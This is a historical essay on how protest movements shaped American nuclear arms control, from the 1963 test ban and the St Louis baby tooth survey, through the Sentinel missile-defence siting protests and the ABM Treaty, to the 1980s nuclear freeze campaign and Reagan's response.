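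The treaty's timing therefore depends on why Khrushchev changed his mind. American protest does not explain this well, because Women Strike for Peace was pressing a government that had already made the offer. The missile crisis and the Soviet quarrel with China, which was about to build its own bomb, are better explanations. Chinese and Soviet delegations were meeting in Moscow during the same weeks as the test ban talks, and the Chinese attacked Soviet policy across the board. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to isolate China as the country that refused to cooperate on an emotional subject. If so, protest helped indirectly, because the treaty could embarrass China only if people around the world cared about the tests.

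### Why the treaty allowed underground tests

The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allows them underground as long as no radioactive debris falls outside the country that conducts the test.

The negotiators left underground tests out of the ban, which removed the need for inspectors on Soviet soil. Other countries can detect an explosion in the air from outside by its sound waves, radio pulse and drifting debris. American acoustic sensors picked up the Soviet test of 1 September 1961 almost at once. An underground explosion produces only a tremor if the rock contains it.

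The treaty removed most of the fallout that had alarmed the public but let the laboratories go on developing weapons, which made it easier for the military to accept. It closely resembled McCone's plan of 1959, which Dulles had rejected as politically impossible. In 1963 it was the most the two sides could agree on.

### Did baby teeth persuade Kennedy?

In a popular version of these events, the St Louis Baby Tooth Survey made Kennedy sign the treaty. *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (The Appendix, 2014) says the survey "ultimately persuaded" him. *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* (UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health) reports that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950, and that these findings were shared with Kennedy and the Senate and led to the treaty.

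The idea for the survey came from the biochemist Herman Kalckar, who proposed in *Nature* in August 1958 that health agencies collect milk teeth. The crown of a tooth takes up strontium as it forms and then keeps it, preserving a record of what the mother and child were eating at that time. The St Louis Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and residents, began collecting teeth that December, directed by the physician Louise Reiss. Volunteers distributed forms through schools, churches and dentists, and each child who gave a tooth received a button that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science". *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) reports that families had donated about 320,000 teeth by the time the survey ended in 1970.

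A single tooth held too little strontium to measure accurately, so researchers grouped the teeth by type, birth date, place and whether the child had been bottle-fed or breast-fed. They crushed each group to powder and measured its ratio of strontium-90 to calcium. The laboratory at Washington University did not open until 1961, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia.

Reiss published the first results in *Science* in late 1961. Her paper, *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, covered 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960. In the incisors of bottle-fed children, strontium-90 tripled from 0.188 sunshine units for births in late 1951 to 0.588 for births in late 1954, though the amounts were small.

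Children start to lose their incisors at about six, so the survey's results always came years after the fallout. The table compares the date of each result with that of the treaty, which the three governments signed on 5 August 1963.

| Published | Finding | Available before the signing? |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1961 | Threefold rise, births of 1951 to 1954 | Yes |
| 1963 | Sevenfold rise, births of 1951 to 1957 | Probably |
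| 1966 | More than thirtyfold rise, births of 1947 to 1958 | No |
| 1969 | 20- to 80-fold rise, births of 1950 to 1963 | No |

Kennedy could not have seen results for children born in 1963, whose milk teeth were still forming when he backed the treaty. Rosenthal, who ran the measurements, found the highest strontium-90 levels in children born in late 1963 and early 1964 (*Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*). The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health also credits the survey with a vital role in Kennedy's decision, but the thirtyfold rise it cites comes from a 1966 paper. The Missouri Encyclopedia suggests that the survey probably contributed to Eisenhower's halt to testing, but that halt began before the survey had collected any teeth.

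Some of the early results may have reached Kennedy. Alvarez and Mangano write that his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, received the results and discussed them with him, but they cite no document for the conversation. Their account is plausible, since following fallout was part of Wiesner's job. But the survey cannot have given Kennedy his support for a test ban, which he had held since 1956, two years before the survey began, and had campaigned on in 1960. His joint proposal with Macmillan for an atmospheric ban also came before Reiss's paper.

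Burr and Montford identify the spread of nuclear weapons as one of Kennedy's central motives for seeking a test ban. In March 1963 he told reporters that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have such weapons in the 1970s, and called this "the greatest possible danger and hazard". He worried most about China. His officials considered military action against the Chinese programme, and he instructed Harriman to find out in Moscow whether Khrushchev might cooperate against it, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

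Fallout troubled Kennedy too. Alvarez and Mangano retell a story from Sorensen's biography in which an adviser told Kennedy that rain brought fallout to earth. Kennedy asked whether it was in the rain outside, then looked out of the window for several minutes without speaking. When he presented the treaty on television on 26 July, he talked about children "with cancer in their bones, with leukemia in their blood", as PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage* notes. He evidently expected this to move viewers, who had learned much of what they knew about fallout from the campaigns.

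Wiesner later credited Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling with persuading Kennedy, and specifically denied that credit to the arms controllers inside the government. Officials seldom give credit away like this, so his statement deserves some weight. But he made it in 1970, when he was a senior administrator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and students there were protesting against military research. It also fits badly with Kennedy's long support for a ban, unless Wiesner was making the more modest and more likely claim that the movement had persuaded Kennedy that a treaty was politically safe.

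### Who led whom in the summer of 1963

The treaty still needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and at first Kennedy was not sure of getting them. According to Cousins, mail to Congress in early August ran about 15 to 1 against the treaty. On 7 August Kennedy met the leaders of the Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban at the White House to plan a campaign. James Wadsworth, who had negotiated on testing for Eisenhower, chaired the committee, and Cousins was one of its organisers. It recruited business leaders, clergy, trade unionists and scientists, placed advertisements and encouraged people to write to their senators.

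The tooth survey's role is better documented at this stage. Eric Reiss, a physician married to Louise Reiss, testified to the Senate in August and cited the build-up of fallout in people as a critical reason to approve the treaty. Barry Commoner, a biologist who helped to found the St Louis committee, recalled in 1997 that parents had besieged the Senate with letters. He thought their ability to spell "strontium 90" and explain why it was dangerous impressed senators more than their fear did. This is an activist's memory from 34 years later, but the survey could have given parents that knowledge, since thousands of families had learned about strontium-90 by sending in teeth, whether or not they ever read the results.

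Public support rose during the summer. In July a Harris poll found that about half of Americans gave a test ban unqualified approval. In August Gallup found 63 per cent in favour of Senate approval and 17 per cent against, and by September Harris put support for the treaty at about 80 per cent. Some of the increase probably reflects the different questions, since the July figure left out people who approved with reservations.

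The JFK Library credits Kennedy with convincing "a fearful public and a divided Senate", while Burr and Montford credit both the White House and years of campaigning by activists. The sequence of events suggests that Kennedy led public opinion that summer. He announced a finished treaty, support grew, and the citizens' committee worked to a plan it had discussed with him. But most Americans had already favoured a mutual halt to testing in 1957. The majority in favour of testing in 1961 came when a mutual halt seemed out of reach. Once Kennedy could offer one that Moscow had signed, many Americans may have returned to their earlier view.

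Kennedy also needed the support of the Joint Chiefs, who agreed to back the treaty on conditions, including a vigorous programme of underground tests and better means of detecting foreign ones. Their consent removed the most dangerous opposition and left Edward Teller and the Republican right without the allies they needed. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, with 25 of the 33 Republicans in favour. Kennedy would probably have lost more votes without the Chiefs' support than without the citizens' campaign, though neither alone explains the margin.

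### More tests and fewer protesters

After the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union never tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere again. Strontium-90 in St Louis milk peaked in June 1963, the month of Kennedy's speech, averaged about 20 sunshine units in the first half of 1964, and fell to about 9 by 1967. China and France refused to sign the treaty. China conducted 22 more atmospheric tests after its first explosion in 1964, and France conducted 50 in the South Pacific.

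Testing as a whole increased. The figures below are approximate, because official counts differ slightly in what they include.

| | Tests before the treaty | Tests after the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 330 (1945 to August 1963) | 700 (to 1992) |
| Soviet Union | 220 (1949 to 1962) | 490 (to 1990) |

The United States conducted about 18 nuclear tests a year before the treaty and about 24 a year after it. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made it easier for the superpowers to develop weapons, because underground testing became routine. The treaty succeeded as a public health measure but did very little to slow the arms race, which Women Strike for Peace had also demanded an end to in its first slogan.

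On 10 October 1963, the day the treaty took effect, the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded Pauling the Peace Prize, as EBSCO notes. The movement shrank all the same. Women Strike for Peace soon made the Vietnam War its main concern. The St Louis committee replaced "Nuclear" with "Environmental" in its name and turned to other kinds of pollution. The historian Paul Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), cites surveys in which 64 per cent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959 and only 16 per cent did in 1964.

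Public attention to nuclear weapons fell before the large American deployments to Vietnam in 1965, so the treaty and the calmer relations after the missile crisis probably explain more of the decline than the war does, though Vietnam would have drawn many activists away in any case. Fallout had made nuclear weapons a household concern by contaminating milk. When testing moved underground, people who had joined the movement for that reason had what they wanted, and those who wanted disarmament lost their most effective argument and most of their allies.

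### Limits on testing in 2025 and 2026

The 1963 treaty remains in force, but the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which prohibits every nuclear explosion, has never taken effect. It has 188 signatories, and Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that a 179th state recently ratified it. Nine states, including the United States and China, must still ratify it before it can enter into force. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, a step that the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups, calls cynical. The major powers refrain from testing under voluntary moratoria that date from the 1990s.

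At the end of October 2025, Donald Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some listeners thought Trump was talking about missiles, and statements by the vice president and the secretary of defense did not settle what he meant. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports warnings from experts that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use them to catch up. Eisenhower's science advisers had made much the same argument for stopping tests in 1958.

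Early in 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Data from the international monitoring network and other seismic stations are inconclusive, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech given on 9 October by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association. Kimball treated Trump's threat to resume nuclear testing as still open but expected substantial opposition from Congress and the public if he tried to carry it out. The 1963 treaty permits only underground tests, so an American test would spread little of the fallout that people protested against in the 1950s.

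The dispute over Lop Nur is hard to resolve because there are no agreed on-site inspections, the same problem that defeated a complete ban in 1963. The 1996 treaty provides for inspections at short notice, but only once it is in force. On 30 September 2026 the American nuclear weapons agency set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). A week later Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported, in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, that the Trump administration was pressing China to let each country visit the other's nuclear sites.

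## Local opposition to missile defence sites and the 1972 ABM Treaty

For five years after the 1963 treaty, few Americans protested against nuclear weapons. Protest revived in late 1968, when the Army looked for sites near large cities for nuclear-armed missiles that would shoot down incoming missiles.

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tracks incoming warheads by radar and fires interceptors to destroy them. Lyndon Johnson's administration announced one such system, Sentinel, in September 1967 as a defence against future Chinese missiles. It had two kinds of interceptor, both with nuclear warheads. Spartan would explode above the atmosphere, hundreds of miles from its base, and Sprint, with a range of about 30 miles, would intercept whatever got through. Against simple missiles, one Spartan base could protect several states and did not need to be near a city. But an attacker could release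 balloons and metal chaff along with the warhead. In space these travel as fast as the warhead, and radar cannot reliably distinguish the warhead from them until the atmosphere slows the lighter objects. By then only a fast interceptor based close to the target could reach the warhead. Time's *The ABM* explained that the Army put Spartans near cities so that it could add Sprints later.

Johnson approved Sentinel against the advice of every past and present presidential science adviser, as Primack and von Hippel recount in *Advice and Dissent* (1974). Richard Nixon, who was preparing to run for president, had threatened to campaign on the lack of a missile defence, and congressional committees were demanding one. Because the decision rested more on political pressure than on technical advice, a change in that pressure could reverse it.

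### Protests near Boston, Chicago and Seattle

Primack and von Hippel write that most educated Americans had ignored the debate over strategic weapons until the government planned to put hydrogen bombs in the suburbs. In June 1968, before the Army had revealed most of its sites, the Senate rejected a one-year delay to the Sentinel missile defence system by 52 votes to 34, according to Voteview's *90th Congress > Senate > Vote 469*.

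According to Time, the noise of a pile driver at night that summer alarmed residents of Lynnfield, near Boston, who soon learned that the first Sentinel base was coming to their area. In November, Army engineers began test drilling at five possible sites around Chicago. *Sentinel in the Backyard* (Selk, 1969) reports that a physicist at nearby Argonne National Laboratory, a government nuclear research centre, noticed the drilling and told the newspapers.

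Physicists also supplied the campaign with technical arguments. In the *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1968), the Chicago chapter of the Federation of American Scientists said that if a Spartan missile exploded by accident in its silo at Libertyville, the suburb the Army eventually chose, it would leave a crater nearly 1,400 feet across, destroy 60 square miles and start fires up to ten miles away. The wind could carry lethal fallout into Chicago. Nearly half a million people lived within 15 miles of the site. The chapter wanted the base at least 100 miles from any large city. It also warned that an enemy might strike the missile bases first.

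The Army replied that safety devices made the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion "essentially nil", but it kept the devices secret. People could agree that the risk was tiny and still disagree about accepting it. Sentinel was to have 480 Spartans outside Hawaii, according to *Chapter 3. Sentinel System*, or about 30 for each missile base. Suppose that each had a one in a million chance of exploding by accident in any year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one explosion somewhere in the country would be

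1 − (1 − 0.000001)^4,800,

or about 0.5 per cent. For people living beside one base it would be about one in 3,300. A planner might accept those odds for a weapon that could save millions of lives, but the neighbours had little reason to if a more distant base would protect them just as well.

The Army could arguably have protected Chicago just as well from a site other than Libertyville. The House Committee on Appropriations' *Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System* (1969), the record of a hearing on 15 January, includes testimony from Chicago congressman Sidney Yates that an Army colonel had conceded this. According to Yates, the colonel said that Spartan missiles at a disused air base in Wisconsin would protect the city equally well against a primitive Chinese attack. General Alfred Starbird, who ran Sentinel, disputed this, but his main argument for Libertyville was that China might later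 add decoys. Defending Chicago against decoys would require short-range interceptors, which he said the Army had no current plan to install at Libertyville.

Starbird told the U.S. House hearing that the Army had kept nuclear anti-aircraft missiles around American cities since 1958 without receiving a complaint. But the Army had never disclosed which bases held the warheads. With Sentinel, residents knew where the weapons would go, and local physicists were telling them what an accident could do.

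The largest recorded meeting took place on 29 January 1969 at the high school in Reading, another Boston suburb. More than 1,000 people came through a blizzard, according to *Sharpner's Pond Sentinel ABM Site*, and heckled the general the Army had sent to reassure them. Near Seattle, a petition against a base on Bainbridge Island, which had about 9,000 residents, reportedly gathered more than 3,000 names. The islanders worried about accidents and about their schools, wells and property.

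### What the opponents wanted

Many local opponents of missile defence sites wanted the missiles somewhere else. Thomas Pelly, the congressman for Bainbridge Island, supported the Sentinel missile defence programme, and the county's commissioners wanted the base elsewhere in the county. Highland Park, a town near Libertyville, asked the Army only to find a less populated area.

Others wanted to stop missile defence altogether. Robert McClory, who represented Libertyville and supported the system, told the House hearing that nine-tenths of the letters he received opposed any ABM system. People who write to Congress are rarely typical, and McClory said many constituents had told him in person that they supported the base or would accept it. Still, the letters show that some opponents objected to more than the location. Today's opposition to data centres has a similar mixture of motives.

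The scientists had broader aims than most of the people living near the sites. The Federation of American Scientists had tried to delay Sentinel in Congress, and turned its attention to the sites after that failed. Stanley Ruby, the Argonne physicist who chaired its Illinois branch, saw only a slim chance of an accident. He objected more to letting the military design the system without outside supervision. Fear of an accident gave the scientists a large audience for the case they had been making against missile defence for years.

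### From Sentinel to Safeguard

Work near Boston continued after Nixon became president on 20 January 1969, and two days later the Army awarded a $2.2 million construction contract for the site. The Reading meeting followed on 29 January. On 31 January Senator Edward Kennedy, by now an ally of the protesters, wrote to the new secretary of defense, Melvin Laird. Kennedy called Sentinel technically deficient, dangerously sited, too expensive and harmful to the prospects of an agreement with Moscow, according to the Historic American Engineering Record's *Safeguard*. The House Armed Services Committee threatened to block land purchases unless the administration reviewed the programme. On 6 February Laird halted the work and ordered a review.

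Construction of Sentinel stopped only eight days after the Reading meeting. The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper that opposed Sentinel, attributed the halt to protest from the community and Congress. Without that protest, a new administration might well have reviewed Sentinel, but it would have had less reason to stop building before finishing the review.

The case for keeping Sentinel unchanged was weak even inside the government. When the National Security Council (1969) discussed missile defence on 5 March, the deputy secretary of defense, David Packard, opened by saying there was "No simple rationale or basis for going ahead". On 14 March Nixon announced that he would substantially modify the programme and acknowledged that it had been the subject of "very strong debate and controversy" (White House, *Press Conference No. 4 of the President of the United States*, 1969). The new version,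 Safeguard, used the same basic equipment, but its main purpose was to protect American missile silos, most of which were in thinly populated states.

Primack and von Hippel call the move away from the cities an obvious response to suburban opposition. Nixon also had a strategic reason for the move, because he believed that defending American cities against Soviet missiles would start an arms race the United States could not win. He had an alternative ready, since the Army had already designed Sentinel to be able to defend silos if necessary. Protest probably explains why the missiles left the suburbs, but strategy better explains why they were assigned to defend silos.

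The change greatly reduced local opposition but did not end it. Several hundred people in Fargo, North Dakota, came to hear another Argonne physicist attack Safeguard and adopted a statement that fallout over wheat fields was no more acceptable than fallout over cities. In May 1970 about 500 people demonstrated at the construction site in Nekoma, though organisers had expected some 2,000. When researchers interviewed local people in 1974, four out of five thought the project had been good for the area, mainly because it brought jobs and business.

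### The Senate vote of August 1969

Nixon still faced a close fight in Congress after moving the bases. In March several former presidential advisers testified to a Senate subcommittee that even Chinese missiles could penetrate the defence and that building it might provoke an arms race. Laird offered a list of independent scientists who took his side, and the subcommittee invited four of them. One declined because his opinions would be "dangerously unqualified", and the other three supported Safeguard without trying to rebut the technical objections.

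The Senate Armed Services Committee approved Safeguard by only 10 votes to 7. According to the University of Toronto's *30 June 1969*, Canada's ambassador reported that a minority of the committee planned to file a report opposing it, which would be the first minority report against a major defence system that most observers could remember.

On 6 August the full Senate voted on two amendments. One, from the Republican Margaret Chase Smith, would have stopped all spending on Safeguard while allowing research on other ABM systems. It tied 50 to 50 and so failed. Vice President Spiro Agnew then voted against it too, but *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style*, in Time, pointed out that a tied amendment fails without his vote. Many accounts still say that he saved the programme. The other amendment, which would have allowed research but no deployment, lost by 51 to 49.

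Opponents of missile defence had gained about 16 votes since June 1968. Suburban fear of accidents cannot directly explain these votes, because Nixon had removed the missiles from the suburbs five months earlier. The protests may have helped indirectly by drawing senators into a subject that most had left to specialists. But the 1968 election had changed the Senate's membership, and the Vietnam War had made many senators more sceptical of the Pentagon. The war probably mattered at least as much as the protests.

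Technical doubts and cost also counted against Safeguard, but neither was new. Eisenhower and Kennedy had refused to deploy missile defences on their scientists' advice, and Johnson had overruled the same advice in 1967. The technical case therefore needed political support to prevail, and both the siting protests and the reaction against the Vietnam War provided it.

### How missile defence entered the talks with Moscow

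The idea of limiting missile defence by agreement predated the siting protests. In early 1967 Johnson asked Congress for money to deploy an ABM system in case he could not agree with Moscow that neither side would build one. The Soviet Union put off serious talks until 1968, and its invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed them again. Nixon noted by hand on *Modified Sentinel System*, a memorandum of 5 March 1969 from his national security adviser, Kissinger, that the Soviets had closed the gap and that "They want to talk".

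The strategic arms talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that Nixon wanted Safeguard largely as a bargaining asset. The Soviet Union was building offensive missiles quickly, and he hoped it would stop in return for limits on American defences. Moscow wanted such limits because it feared American ABM technology. According to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*, a Pentagon official called Safeguard a "catalyst" for the agreement after the treaty. On this view, the protesters nearly prevented the treaty, because the United States would have had little to trade if they had stopped the programme in 1969.

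But Nixon had a reason to trade Safeguard away quickly, because Congress might soon abolish it. An August 1970 attempt to remove money for additional Safeguard sites failed by only 52 votes to 47, according to Voteview. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, finds that Congress would pay for only a few sites. Cameron concludes that the one-vote margin of 1969 became a sign of how hard it would be to win money for any new nuclear programme. By late 1970 the talks had stalled, and Nixon had little progress to show on Vietnam or China. He needed a success, so the White House sped up the negotiations. In May 1971 the two governments agreed to combine a treaty on missile defence with some limits on offensive weapons.

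These two arguments are compatible. Nixon could trade Safeguard because the Senate had not cancelled it, and he had reason to trade it soon because the Senate still might. Opponents of missile defence therefore helped to produce the treaty partly because they came close to stopping Safeguard but did not succeed.

Soviet interest made a treaty possible, and the siting protests probably had more effect on its content. In early 1969 Nixon and Kissinger still wanted a system that could protect the whole country from small or accidental attacks, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. By the time Nixon signed the treaty, Congress had refused to pay for such a system, so he and Kissinger gave up little by agreeing to ban it. Without the protests, the Army might have been building several bases near cities when the talks began, and Nixon would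 have found a ban harder to accept.

### The treaty and the American withdrawal

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each side two sites, one for its capital and one for a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. It also restricted radars and banned systems based at sea, in the air or in space. Each side could check the other's compliance by satellite, which avoided the dispute over inspectors that had blocked a complete test ban. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers.

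The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. In 1974 the two governments reduced the limit to one site each. The United States completed only the site in North Dakota, which became fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it.

In December 2001 George W. Bush gave the six months' notice the treaty required, arguing that it prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states that had a few missiles. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The interceptors the United States has since deployed against long-range missiles carry no nuclear warheads, and most are at Fort Greely in Alaska, about 100 miles from the nearest city.

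## The American nuclear freeze campaign and Reagan's arms control policy

The 1972 agreements restricted missile defences but left both superpowers free to build better missiles. By 1980 the Senate had shelved SALT II, and each side was developing weapons accurate enough to destroy missiles in their silos. Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that both countries stop expanding and improving their nuclear arsenals.

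### Forsberg's proposal

Forsberg had worked at a peace research institute in Stockholm and later founded her own small institute in Massachusetts. In December 1979 she spoke to a meeting of peace groups, several of which wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons unilaterally. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she told them that most Americans would agree if the demand applied to the Soviet Union too. The Gallup polls of 1957 and 1958, in which people favoured a mutual halt to testing but not one that sounded unilateral, suggest she was right.

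Her institute and three peace organisations published her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* in April 1980. It proposed that both governments adopt "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons", and of the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, both countries would stop making plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons, assembling warheads, and testing warheads or missiles. They could still repair existing weapons and replace worn-out ones with the same model. Talks on reductions would follow.

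Forsberg particularly wanted to stop the new, more accurate missiles, because they could make it tempting to strike first in a crisis. Suppose that each side has 100 missiles in silos, that each missile carries ten warheads, and that an attacker aims two warheads at every silo. The attacker needs only 20 missiles for this and keeps the other 80. If each warhead independently has a probability *p* of destroying its target, the expected number of silos that survive is

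100 × (1 − *p*)^2.

When *p* is 0.8, four missiles survive, with 40 warheads. When *p* is 0.6, 16 survive, with 160 warheads. Both superpowers also had missiles on submarines, so neither attack would have been safe, but the second would clearly have been riskier. Supporters of the freeze argued that a ban on missile tests would move both sides towards the second case, because commanders would slowly lose confidence in weapons they could not test.

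Reagan's officials replied that the Soviet Union was already ahead in large land-based missiles, so a freeze would make the American disadvantage permanent. In Europe it would preserve some 600 Soviet intermediate-range missiles, for which the United States had no equivalent. Some supporters of earlier arms control agreements objected that such a broad ban would take years to negotiate, partly because it might need more intrusive inspections than Moscow would accept. But Forsberg expected a complete halt to be easier to check than SALT's complicated limits.

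*Framing Matters*, published by Common Dreams (2012), attributes the campaign's growth to its clear demand, which people could understand without knowing anything about warheads or launchers. But neither the strategic freeze resolution the Senate passed in 1970 nor the freeze Senator Mark Hatfield proposed in 1979 had started a mass movement. The new administration made the difference in 1981. Ronald Reagan began a large nuclear build-up, some of his officials talked about winning a nuclear war, and in October he said that such a war might stay limited to Europe. This frightened people, and Forsberg's proposal gave them something specific to ask for.

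### From town meetings to Central Park

Campaigners presented the freeze as a mainstream cause. They put their headquarters in St Louis rather than on the East Coast, and they took the proposal to churches, trade unions, town meetings and local ballots. The freeze won early votes by wide margins.

| Date | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Towns in western Massachusetts | 59 of 62 in favour |
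| March 1982 | Vermont town meetings | 159 of 180 in favour |
| September and November 1982 | State ballots | 9 of 10 in favour (Arizona against) |
| Autumn 1982 | City and county ballots | 34 of 37 in favour |

About a third of the American electorate could vote on the freeze in 1982. By the campaign's own count, 11.6 million people voted for it and 7.9 million against.

On 12 June 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament, nearly a million people gathered in New York's Central Park under the slogan "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs". It was the largest political rally the country had seen. The campaign also delivered more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations.

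The campaign probably mobilised a majority that already existed. In June 1981, when few Americans had heard of the freeze, 72 per cent told Gallup they would favour an agreement with the Soviet Union to build no more nuclear weapons. In five polls in 1983, support for the freeze averaged 72 per cent and opposition 20 per cent. The questions differed, but the campaign seems to have made an existing opinion more salient rather than changed many minds.

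By Graham's thresholds, support above 70 per cent should have led opponents to stop challenging the freeze. They did not, and the vote in California helps to explain why. After a hard-fought campaign in which supporters spent about $2 million on advertising, the freeze passed there by only 52 per cent to 48. Many Americans wanted a freeze, but not enough to vote against a politician who rejected it. Californians elected Pete Wilson, who opposed the freeze, to the Senate on the same day they approved it. The historian Henry Maar points out in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that two years earlier, in western Massachusetts, the freeze had carried 30 of the 33 communities that voted for Reagan.

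### The House resolution and the MX missile

Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution on 10 March 1982, and allies introduced the same text in the House. The resolution was non-binding. It was also weaker than Forsberg's proposal because it asked the two governments to "decide when and how to achieve" a freeze rather than to adopt one immediately. Reagan supported a rival resolution that called for cuts to equal levels first and a freeze afterwards. On 5 August the House rejected the freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 and passed the president's version.

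Freeze supporters claimed the issue won the Democrats 20 to 30 House seats that November. The Democrats gained 26, but unemployment was above 10 per cent, which could easily explain a loss of that size for the president's party.

The new House took up the freeze in March 1983, and opponents tried to delay it and load it with amendments. A letter of 21 March, now in the Reagan Library, thanked the chairman of the Counter Freeze Committee for "stopping the Nuclear Freeze movement in its tracks". But on 4 May the House passed the resolution by 278 votes to 149, and both sides claimed victory. As amended, it required negotiators to maintain "essential equivalence" between the two arsenals, protected American weapons research and safety improvements, and would end the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time. On 31 October the Republican Senate set a freeze amendment aside by 58 votes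 to 40.

The freeze resolution could not stop any weapon, but Congress controlled funding, and at the end of 1982 it withheld money for the MX, a new land-based missile with ten warheads. Protest was one reason, but the Pentagon had also failed to find a convincing way to protect the missile from a Soviet attack, and an earlier plan to move it around the deserts of Utah and Nevada had met strong local opposition, including from the Mormon Church.

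To win back funding for the MX missile, Reagan had to satisfy members of Congress who would approve it only if he was also negotiating seriously. *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* reports that Robert McFarlane, who became his national security adviser in 1983, told Wittner that money for weapons required political support, which in turn required "an arms control policy worthy of the name". Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan after the 1984 election that Congress would not support important weapons "without meaningful negotiations".

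This gave Congress influence over the American negotiating position. In 1983 moderate senators proposed a "build-down", under which each side would retire two old warheads for every new one it deployed, and by October the administration had included a version in its proposals. But the same bargain also helped the MX missile win funding. Congress authorised money for it soon after the House passed the freeze resolution, and some members voted for both. They could tell voters that they had supported the freeze without giving up a weapon it would have banned. Even so, Congress eventually paid to deploy only 50 of the 200 missiles once planned.

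### The White House response

David Gergen, the White House communications director, later recalled that many of his colleagues saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of their defence programme. Documents from the time support him. On 16 April 1982 Red Cavaney, an aide, warned that the freeze was likely to push almost every issue except jobs out of public debate. He wrote that neutralising the movement completely would be "exceedingly difficult", so he proposed to limit its influence through the media. James Cicconi, an assistant to the chief of staff, thought the administration would have to adopt the language of a freeze to win over any significant part of the movement.

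In a memorandum of 22 April in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze/Nuclear Policy (3)* (2021), William Clark, then the national security adviser, called the nuclear issue perhaps "the most important national security opportunity and challenge" of the administration. He wanted to persuade frightened Americans that Reagan's policies were the best way to prevent nuclear war, and he warned that a "peace offensive" without new initiatives would meet with cynicism. He recommended that Reagan go on television before a trip to Europe in June, present his arms control proposals and suggest a date for talks on strategic weapons. He thought this could be the key to winning public support until the midterm elections in November.

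Maar concludes that Clark wanted to hide the White House's interest from the activists. But Clark's sentence contains a typing error. He wrote that the fact that activists had the administration's attention "should be be kept secret". He probably meant "should not be", since he went on to recommend making the effort known without fanfare and meeting some of the activists.

Clark called officials from several departments to the Situation Room on 28 April, and their work led to a standing body, the Nuclear Arms Control Information Policy Group. McFarlane told the officials that they and their deputies must each make at least four public appearances against the freeze within 30 days. The administration also lobbied in states about to vote. Elizabeth Dole, who ran the White House office for relations with outside groups, set up a "Wisconsin Anti Freeze Effort". Wisconsin and all but one of the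 other states passed the freeze anyway.

An unsigned paper in the same file as Clark's memorandum advised against accusing the movement of communist links without good evidence, because a witch hunt would almost certainly fail. Reagan nonetheless said in November 1982 that foreign agents had helped instigate the campaign. The FBI had found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it, and a declassified version of the bureau's report appeared the following March.

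Soviet support may have done the campaign more harm than good. Khrushchev's halt to testing had embarrassed Washington in 1958, but Leonid Brezhnev's call for a freeze in May 1982 helped Reagan's allies portray the campaign as a Soviet cause. The Soviet Union proposed a freeze at the United Nations in October 1983, soon after it had shot down a Korean airliner, and few Americans paid attention.

### What changed between 1982 and 1984

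Reagan's language changed quickly. In a radio address on 17 April 1982 he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told people protesting against nuclear war that he was with them. Ground Zero Week, a programme of public events about nuclear war in 650 communities, began the next day, and Clark praised the address as "perfectly timed". But Reagan's new tone was not consistent, and in March 1983 he first called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", in a speech asking evangelical Christians to reject the freeze.

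Protest probably affected the date of the strategic arms talks more than the decision to hold them. Reagan had promised such talks in November 1981, before the freeze reached Congress, but the imposition of martial law in Poland that December made it awkward to begin. On 31 March 1982 he invited Moscow to join him in deep cuts. A newspaper report in a pack compiled by the Congressional Reference Division described this pledge as designed to stem the drive for a freeze. He presented the American proposal in a speech at Eureka College on 9 May, much as Clark had recommended, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) began in Geneva at the end of June.

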